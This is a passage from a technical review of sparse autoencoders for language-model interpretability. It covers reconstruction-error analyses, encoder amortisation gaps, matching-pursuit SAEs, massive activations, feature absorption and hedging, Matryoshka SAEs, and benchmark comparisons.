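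The loss still needs squared error because rotating all the vectors together would leave every retrained probe's predictions unchanged but make the vectors useless to the frozen language model.

Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 32 active on average. Within each pair, the new loss reduced distortion by 10.6 to 11.4%, but it changed the squared error by at most 0.3%, so the two SAEs had practically the same FVU. The new loss preserved about two thirds of random targets clearly better and roughly one in ten clearly worse.

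Preserving readouts did not consistently help the language model. Compared with ordinary SAEs, the new SAEs gave a 1 to 3% lower KL divergence on ordinary text, but the model's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The new loss also did not make individual latents better detectors of known concepts. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did very slightly worse with the new loss.

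## What the reconstructions still miss

Losses based on the model's output reduce the damage from reconstruction error, but some error remains even with these losses and the newer activation functions. Some of it arises because the encoder has to choose all its latents in a single step. The rest is partly predictable and sometimes unusually harmful. In models with a few enormous activations, the standard score can understate the error in most directions by a factor of hundreds.

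### Replacing the encoder with a search

An SAE needs a good dictionary and a good way of combining a few of its directions for each activation vector. To find out how well the encoder does the combining, researchers can keep the trained dictionary, discard the encoder and search for the best latent values directly:

$$\min_{f\,\ge\,0}\;\Big\|x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero values}$$

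They call this inference-time optimisation, because the search takes place when someone uses the SAE and not during training.

In their work on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a search algorithm called gradient pursuit to estimate how well any encoder could reconstruct activations with a given dictionary. The algorithm repeatedly adds the latent that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, then adjusts the values of all the latents chosen so far. It isn't guaranteed to find the best reconstruction, so the team treated its result as a rough upper limit. Gated encoders came much closer to this limit than ordinary ones did, and correcting the ordinary SAEs' shrinkage did not eliminate the difference.

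The search works with any number of latents $k$, so a single dictionary gives a whole Pareto frontier of sparsity and reconstruction quality. With only 10 latents, the search did better using dictionaries from SAEs trained at an L0 of about 100 than from those trained at about 10. A strong sparsity penalty may therefore harm the dictionary as well as the latent values. However, ordinary SAEs have many weak activations that inflate their L0, so an SAE with an L0 of 100 may be sparser in practice than it looks.

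### Why one pass cannot be exact

The amortisation gap is how far an encoder falls short of the best possible search. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for every activation vector.

A small example shows why an SAE's encoder isn't flexible enough. Suppose three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Feature 1 has strength 2, feature 2 has strength 1, and feature 3 is absent. If each latent's template is the same as its direction, the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Feature 2 adds 1 to its own latent's reading, but interference from feature 1 subtracts 1, so the encoder misses feature 2.

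A better template can't solve this in general. Latent 2's template would have to give a reading of 1 on the latent's own direction and exactly 0 on each of the other two, because any other reading there would distort the latent's value when two features are present together. The three directions add up to zero, so any template's readings on them must also add up to zero, but the required readings add up to 1.

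O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a general version of this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume $N$ features in fewer than $N$ dimensions, with at least two features able to be active at once and enough dimensions for a perfect search to recover every allowed combination. If $W$ is the $N \times N$ matrix of every template's reading on every feature's direction, exact recovery requires $W$ to be the identity matrix, which has rank $N$. But the readings all pass through the activation vector, so the rank of $W$ can't exceed the number of dimensions, which is less than $N$. The proof is for ReLU, but the same problem applies to TopK and JumpReLU because they leave the readings of active latents unchanged.

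The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible combination, so we can't infer from it how large the gap is on typical data. Earlier theorems, which O'Neill's team discusses, show that a one-pass encoder close to the true dictionary can pick the right latents with high probability if the features are active at random.

### How large the encoder's gap is

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They scored each method by how well its latents correlated with the true feature strengths. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than an SAE's encoder, and a search starting from the SAE's latents scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, classical sparse coding, which searches during training too, scored more than 10% higher than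 the SAE. The extra hidden layer's advantage grew slightly in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

Adding a hidden layer to the encoder gave a modest gain on a real language model. For layer 9 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary ReLU SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.061 at an L0 of about 36. The SAE with the hidden layer had an error of 0.055 at an L0 of about 31, which is 10% less error with fewer active latents, but its encoder had about 11 times as many weights. The comparison didn't include TopK or JumpReLU, which might have achieved a similar improvement without the extra layer. A sparse coding method had a higher error of 0.070, but it used only about 19 latents, not counting negligible values, and the team had not optimised it for an experiment of this size.

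### Matching pursuit inside the SAE

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built a search into the SAE itself. Their MP-SAE replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993, and learns the dictionary with the search in place. It starts with the residual $r = x - b_{\text{dec}}$ and all latent values at zero, then repeats three operations:

$$j = \arg\max_i\; d_i\cdot r, \qquad f_j \leftarrow f_j + d_j\cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j\cdot r)\,d_j$$

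It finds the direction that best matches the residual, adds the match to that latent's value, and subtracts the latent's new contribution from the residual. In the example with three directions, the squared error starts at 3 and falls as follows:

| Step | Latent chosen | Amount added | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

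The one-pass encoder does only the first of these steps. Subtracting feature 1's contribution reveals feature 2, and the later steps correct both values. After four steps the values are 1.88 and 0.94, and they keep approaching 2 and 1.

Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the amount added, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse. A user can therefore choose the sparsity after training, which an ordinary TopK SAE doesn't allow. However, encoding is slower, because each step has to compare the residual with the dictionary again.

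On four vision models, MP-SAEs explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. There is much less evidence for language models. Costa's team tested a transformer with four layers and about a million parameters, trained on simple stories. They trained an MP-SAE and a TopK SAE with 100 active latents. When they allowed more than 100 after training, the MP-SAE's error kept falling while the TopK SAE's rose sharply. This shows that an MP-SAE can use more latents than it was trained with, but not that it would reconstruct a large language model's activations better than a well-tuned TopK or JumpReLU SAE.

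The directions in the MP-SAE dictionaries also overlapped more than those in other SAEs, but the directions of latents active on the same input overlapped less. A one-pass encoder has trouble with similar directions because each one responds to the other's feature. Matching pursuit can keep both in the dictionary because, once it has chosen one, little of the residual is left for the other to match.

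### Finding more than the model can read

Bricken and colleagues avoided search algorithms because such algorithms might recover features that the language model can't access. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial activations with known features, provides the clearest support for this concern. As the overlap between features increased, most SAEs explained less of the variance, but MP-SAEs explained more, even as their latents matched the true features less closely.

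For example, matching pursuit can use the three directions in the plane to approximate any vector in that plane as closely as one likes, even if the vector is pure noise. A low error therefore doesn't imply that the features matching pursuit found were in the vector. According to the benchmark paper, this may be why SAEs with simple encoders have been so hard to beat in practice.

O'Neill's team considers the restriction to simple encoders too strict. A language model's activations come from many rounds of attention and MLP layers, so a one-layer encoder may be too weak to decompose them. The team also found that adding a hidden layer didn't make the latents less interpretable. GPT-4o wrote explanations for 500 latents from each method and used them to predict which new examples would activate each latent. The median F1 score was 0.83 with the extra hidden layer and about 0.6 for the ordinary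 SAE. But the explanations were based on only the ten strongest activations of each latent, and these scores don't measure whether the language model uses the latents.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that language models can pack features too densely for a linear encoder to separate. It proposes adding learned refinement steps to a TopK encoder and keeping at most $k$ latents after each step. The number of steps doesn't depend on how many latents are active, as it does in matching pursuit.

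The disagreement is hard to settle with reconstruction scores. Even if a later layer can't read a feature in one step, several layers together might. To find out, researchers would have to change features that only a search can detect and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, which none of these experiments did. For now, the synthetic results are a good reason not to treat a search's lower error as progress in itself.

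### Errors that do more damage than random ones

In GPT-2 small, SAE errors change the model's predictions more than random noise of the same length. Wes Gurnee (2024) showed this in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* by comparing the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector with a random vector at the same distance from the original. The SAE's reconstruction changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. The effect appeared at every layer, and shrinkage did not explain it.

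A random direction is a very lenient comparison, so this result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that SAEs systematically lose the information that matters most. Suppose a model with 768 dimensions is sensitive to only a tenth of them. A random error then has about 10% of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions. A real activation vector could easily have half its squared length there, and so could the SAE's error, which is the part of that vector the SAE fails to reconstruct. This could happen even if the SAE reconstructs the sensitive and insensitive dimensions equally well.

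Lee and Heimersheim (2024) followed this up in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* with random changes that better matched the variation in real activations. Compared with these, the damage from SAE errors was no longer unusually large. Gurnee's measurements are still a reason to train on the model's output, but they are weak evidence that SAEs are especially prone to losing important information.

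### The part of the error a linear map can predict

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) looked for patterns in an SAE's reconstruction error, which they call "dark matter". They trained a linear regression to predict each error vector from the original activation vector. It predicted about half of the error, and another regression predicted more than 90% of the variation in the error's size.

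When a linear map can predict an SAE's error, the cause is often simple. If the dictionary has no direction for some feature, that feature's whole contribution goes into the error, and a linear probe can usually recover the feature's strength from the activation vector. Error from shrinkage is also linearly predictable, since an SAE that reproduces every activation vector $x$ at 80% of its length has an error of exactly $0.2x$.

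The way the encoder selects active latents causes a different kind of error. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and its feature's strength varies. When the strength is 0.9, the error is 0.9, but when the strength is 1.1, the error is zero. No linear function fits this pattern well. Some of the nonlinear error may therefore come from the SAE itself, which Engels and his co-authors call introduced error, rather than from features that the language model represents nonlinearly.

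They found several signs that the nonlinear part of the error was different in kind from the linear part. It seemed to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn, and new SAEs trained on it performed worse than those trained on the linear part. Its share of the damage to the model's predictions was still about as large as its share of the error. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. A bigger dictionary therefore doesn't just recover what the smaller one missed, which fits the apparently irreducible term in OpenAI's scaling laws.

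Costa's team suggests instead that the dark matter may contain features that contribute ordinary directions to the activation vector but that a single linear reading can't detect. Feature 2 in the three-direction example is like this. If so, a search should recover much of the missing part. Engels and his co-authors tried one such search, gradient pursuit, with existing dictionaries, and it reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. Predictions based on the SAE latents of earlier layers reduced it more. These results count against the idea that a weak encoder is the main cause, though a dictionary trained together with the search, as in an MP-SAE, might do better than one trained for an ordinary encoder.

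### Massive activations and the missing variance

In many models, the first principal component dominates the variance because of massive activations, a few values that become enormous on a few tokens. Early MLP layers produce these values, which help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention almost regardless of what the text is about.

Delisle and Tan show how this distorts the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If $w$ is the first component's share of the variance, then

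$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where "content" means every other direction. SAEs reproduce the first component almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the content FVU is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported one. In GPT-2, where $w$ is 96.85%, the factor is about 32. An SAE that reproduced this one direction and nothing else would already explain 96.85% of the variance.

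They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The table gives the results for six of these models on new text. The last column covers SAEs trained with the first component removed, the same fix that made important latents recur across runs.

| Model | First component's share of variance | Reported FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU, first component removed in training |
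|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.223 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.215 |

The two scores rank the SAEs very differently. Gemma-2-9B's SAE is the worst in the table by reported FVU, with about 180 times the error of Qwen's. But Qwen's is the worst by content FVU, and Gemma-2-9B's is better than three of the others. Differences in reported FVU between models therefore reflect their massive activations more than the quality of their SAEs.

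These SAEs were small, with only four latents per dimension, and trained on 5 million tokens, so larger ones should have a lower content FVU. Even so, the small SAEs had learned a good deal about the content. In GPT-2, the SAE left 14% of the content variance unexplained, compared with 36% for the best 64 principal components chosen for each token.

Massive activations also use up latents. On the 1.4% of GPT-2 tokens with the largest vectors, about 63 of the 64 active latents had directions partly aligned with the first component. In Qwen, about 27 latents were also partly aligned with it on ordinary tokens. Removing the component before training freed these latents for other content and reduced Qwen's content error by 34% and the increase in its loss from splicing by 44%. In the other models, content error fell by only 1 to 5%, so in most models massive activations hide the remaining error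 but cause little of it.

Content FVU isn't a perfect replacement for the usual score, because the model's attention sinks depend on the first component and an SAE that got it wrong could do great damage. Content FVU also still gives the most weight to the remaining directions that vary most. The distortion depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component accounts for about 94% of the variance in the middle of the model but only 11% at the final layer.

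The gap between content FVU and total FVU in publicly released SAEs depends mainly on how their developers treated large vectors. In the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the median content FVU was 2 to 5% higher than the total FVU. OpenAI's figure depends on its rescaling of the vectors. On the original scale, one of its SAEs had a content FVU 10.9 times its total FVU. For Gemma Scope 2, the median ratio of content to total FVU was 2.1, so a reported FVU of 0.10 would correspond to a content FVU of about 0.21.

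For Qwen-Scope, the ratio was 99 when the test data included extremely long vectors. Qwen's team had discarded such vectors in training but did not publish the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed only about 0.8% of the vectors at the layers they tested but lowered the ratio to about 1.03.

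## Whether better reconstruction gives better latents

Researchers have mostly judged new SAEs by how closely they reconstruct activation vectors at a given L0. This makes sense if the SAE with the lower error also has latents closer to the model's features. The newer designs beat the original ReLU design on most other tests, but reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to which newer design is best. Training for sparsity and training for accurate reconstruction can each push an SAE towards the wrong latents.

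### Fidelity and seven other measures

To compare designs on more than fidelity, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs for SAEBench. They covered seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries. The SAEs had between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000, and the team trained them on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. SAEBench has eight measures:

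| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the spliced model predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict a latent's activity from an explanation |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier can recognise a concept from one or a few latents |
| Absorption | How often a general latent is silent while a more specific one is active |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others |
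| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier, such as one that confuses profession with gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |

Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss on Gemma, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. The other measures gave different rankings. Matryoshka SAEs were fifth on fidelity but generally did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at an L0 of 40 to 200. P-annealing consistently beat gated SAEs on absorption, although gated SAEs recovered more of the loss. ReLU was worst on fidelity but had the best single-latent probing scores when its L0 was above 200.

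Dictionary size gives even clearer evidence because researchers can vary it within one design. Increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved both loss recovered and automated interpretability. But it worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and lowered SCR scores in most of them.

However, two of the five tests that favour Matryoshka SAEs, SCR and TPP, are unreliable. In Chanin's audit of SAEBench, when these tests removed 500 latents, both gave lower scores to SAEs that had trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, SCR scored a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, even when it removed only 10 latents. At that setting, TPP scores barely correlated with how well the dictionary matched the true features. Sparse probing was more reliable, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features the SAEs could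 be expected to cover at least partly. RAVEL's main score barely changed when Chanin repeated the test, but the test needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check it against known features. Chanin left out the absorption test because it detects one specific fault.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described latents that seem to represent a general property but do not activate on some tokens that have it. On those tokens a more specific latent activates instead, and its direction includes the general property.

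Suppose a model has a feature for "starts with S", with direction $a$, and another for the word "short", with direction $b$. The directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1. "Short" always starts with S, so its activation vector is $a + b$, while that of any other S word is just $a$. If 5 of every 100 S words are "short", an SAE with two latents can represent them in two ways:

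| | Correct latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | $a$ | $a$ |
| Direction of latent 2 | $b$ | $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Active on "short" | both, with value 1 | only latent 2, with value 1.41 |
| Total activations over 100 words | 105 | 100 |
| Sum of latent values over 100 words | 105 | 102.1 |
| Total squared error, no limit on active latents | 0 | 0 |
| Total squared error, at most one active latent per word | 5 | 0 |

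An ordinary encoder can produce the absorbed version. If latent 1 has the template $a - b$, its reading is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short". L0 and L1 penalties both favour absorption, and so does TopK with $k = 1$, because the absorbed latents reconstruct better with the same number active. In a toy model with four features, an L1 SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the more general one.

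The same thing happens in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Its latent 6510 detects words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short", where latent 1085 activates instead. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for "starts with S". But it activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

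To check whether the model used this contribution, the team prompted it for the first letter of "short" and removed latents one at a time. Removing latent 1085 harmed the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. After they took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent had no significant effect. The model therefore had the information that "short" starts with S, but anyone watching only the "starts with S" latent would have missed it.

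Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own L1 and TopK SAEs for other models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. But the tests covered only first letters, chosen because the answers are easy to check, and the rate for other concepts could be quite different. Absorption would be most serious for someone using a latent to monitor a model for deception, since the latent could look reliable on its strongest examples and still miss whole categories of deception.

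### Hedging

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together, because this lowers its reconstruction error.

Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the directions $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is present on a fifth of the tokens that contain $a$. A latent that points exactly along $a$ misses $b$, so the average squared error over all tokens that contain $a$ is 0.20. Ignoring the biases, the best direction is about $a + 0.24b$, scaled to length one, which lowers the error to 0.15 even though the latent is now slightly wrong on every token. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because $b$ never occurs without $a$, so the mixture doesn't make the latent active more often. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for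 one can include a negative amount of the other.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the team added 64 latents to trained SAEs and trained them further, alongside unmodified copies. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones learned, their directions should shift along those of the new latents. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2b, one added latent learned to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links.

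The shifts were larger than expected by chance at every dictionary size tested on Gemma, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much larger at about 4,000 latents or fewer. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so changing the size can't remove both.

### The wrong L0

Setting L0 too low has a similar effect to making the dictionary too small. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 perpendicular features, an average of 11 active at a time, and made some features more or less likely to occur together. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together. With an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many were correct.

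They then gave an SAE the correct dictionary and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. The correct SAE has to leave out several features completely, while mixed latents can recover part of them. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training can move away from it even if it starts there.

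This is the most direct evidence against judging SAEs by their Pareto frontier. In the usual comparison at a low L0, a method that found exactly the right features would rank below one that found the wrong ones.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the decoder directions overlap, because latents that share features should point in more similar directions. In BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best at around the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may be too sparse.

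A target of 200 is far from certain, though. At one Gemma layer the overlap barely changed over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were cleanest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, and SAEBench recommends 50 to 150 as a compromise between its measures. A single average L0 may also be too low for some latents and too high for others.

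In the toy model, an SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 did not fully recover. This favours lowering L0 gradually during training, as Makhzani and Frey did. With Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe, L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE deliberately gives up some fidelity to reduce absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activation vector on their own. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

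$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of five sizes.

In the "short" example, suppose that only the "starts with S" latent belongs to the smallest dictionary. If this latent is active on "short", the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1, because it misses only $b$. If the latent is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption still means one fewer active latent, but it now adds to the reconstruction error.

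On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter, on average | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka SAE left about 7% more variance unexplained than BatchTopK but had a tenth of the absorption. Its latents were about as interpretable by automated scoring, and at higher L0 it did about as little damage to the model's predictions. Training took about 50% longer. Even without SCR and TPP, these results are strong evidence that slightly worse reconstruction can come with better latents.

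The problem also appears outside the first-letter task. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including names. The corresponding latent in a dictionary of 1,000 did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had the specific latents and kept the general one intact.

But the inner dictionaries are small, so they are prone to hedging. In their hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues propose giving them less weight in the loss. When each level was weighted 0.75 times as much as the next larger one, results on sparse probing and feature splitting were better than those of both standard Matryoshka SAEs and ordinary SAEs, and absorption remained low. However, no single weight can balance hedging and absorption for every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse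 Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting does not ensure that the same latents recur from one training run to the next.

### No canonical set of latents

All these corrections assume that there is a right dictionary to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts.

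To test completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents and two from Gemma Scope. Adding a latent unlike any in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had been missing information. Adding one that resembled an existing latent usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. These similar latents were useful only as replacements for the ones they resembled. Bussmann and colleagues' summary of this work says that when the dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts. Many of the others describe the same information more sparsely.

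To test whether latents have smaller parts, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Sparsity encourages an SAE to combine concepts in this way, just as it favours a single latent for the word "the" in physics texts over separate latents for "the" and for physics.

The Einstein result is weaker evidence about the language model itself. A model could use a separate feature for Einstein whose direction happens to be close to a sum of other directions. The evidence against completeness is stronger, because the added latents measurably reduced the error.

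SAEs also don't learn a unique set of latents. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30% of their latents. Delisle and Tan's results suggest that massive activations cause some of this variation, at least among the latents that matter most to predictions. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, rather than abandoning SAEs.

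### Interpreting random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAE latents from transformers with random weights look about as interpretable as those from trained ones. They trained TopK SAEs on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of these models. The first version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, the second did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, and the third used the weights from before training began. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that even repeated words got unrelated vectors.

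For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents, then used the explanations to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated those latents. The control scored far below both the trained and the random models. Most of the usual reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered is meaningless for a random model, since such a model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

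The latents differed between the trained and random models. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while most latents in the random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Bricken's group had seen similar latents when they shuffled their small model's weights. SAEs can therefore still reflect what a model has learned.

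In 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines that use random features. Chanin reports that the baselines matched the trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. This casts doubt on more of the standard tests, including sparse probing, which otherwise did well in Chanin's audit.

### Probing and steering

If SAE latents correspond to a model's concepts, they should be useful for detecting and changing those concepts. In 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested detection on more than 100 classification tasks, comparing probes that use a few SAE latents with logistic regression on the activation vectors. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression with little training data, with wrong labels and on text unlike the training examples. A small set of meaningful latents ought to help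 in these conditions.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested steering, which means changing a model's activations to alter what it writes. Steering with SAE latents worked less well than asking for a concept in the prompt, and less well than steering with the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on a safety-relevant probing task and announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

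Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 explains some of the failures. If a latent mixes several features, strengthening it pushes the model towards combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that is a dog, a cat and a fish at once. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the steering tests with a higher L0. Their probing scores improved as L0 rose to about 200, but that alone doesn't show that SAEs can match logistic regression.

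The comparisons also somewhat disadvantage SAEs, because the other methods start with a named concept and usually with labelled examples. An SAE learns its dictionary without either, so it can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, such as the base64 latent that puzzled Bricken's group. The negative results are good evidence that someone who already knows the concept and has labels should try a simple probe first. They are much weaker evidence about how useful SAEs are for exploration, which is harder to score.

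Laboratories have continued to provide SAEs for this kind of research, including Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind presented Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025 as a way to help safety researchers understand complex model behaviour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also mention SAEs for biology and chemistry models, for which researchers often have no labelled concepts to build a probing benchmark from.

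### Certifying the spliced model

A separate line of work asks when an SAE preserves enough of a model's behaviour to be trusted at all. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived a guarantee in June 2026. They splice in the reconstruction, measure the damage on a sample of text and use the result to bound the original model's average loss on all text from the same source:

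$$R(M) \le \hat{R}_{\text{SAE}} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + \text{sampling error}$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's true average loss, and $\hat{R}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the measured loss of the spliced model when it can use only latents seen on an earlier sample. $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average difference in loss between the original and the spliced model. $\hat{\eta}$ is how often a new text needs a latent outside the earlier sample, and $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses. The bound holds with a chosen probability, and the sampling error shrinks as the number of test texts grows.

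The SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all passed with between 2,000 and about 5,000 test sequences, even under a stricter version of the bound. In Llama, the result depended heavily on the layer. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 16.97 bits for Llama, compared with 5.29 bits for the original model.

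| Layer | Loss with the reconstruction, bits | Same top prediction as the original | Bound with unlimited test data, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | 26.3 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15% | 19.3 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 12.5 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 7.2 |

Llama's layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 can never pass, however much test data there is. Their reconstructions were already less accurate, and the layers above amplified the errors. GPT-2 small showed much less difference between layers. The very high losses in Llama's early layers may also be partly due to the test, which keeps only the largest latent values even if the SAE was not trained that way.

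Failing this test is more informative than passing it. Layer 20 passes even though the spliced model's top prediction matches the original's on only 36% of tokens. If no latents were missing from the earlier sample, a reconstruction that raised Llama's loss from 5.3 to about 11 bits could still pass, given enough data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour, so an SAE could easily pass with latents that are absorbed, mixed or impossible to interpret.
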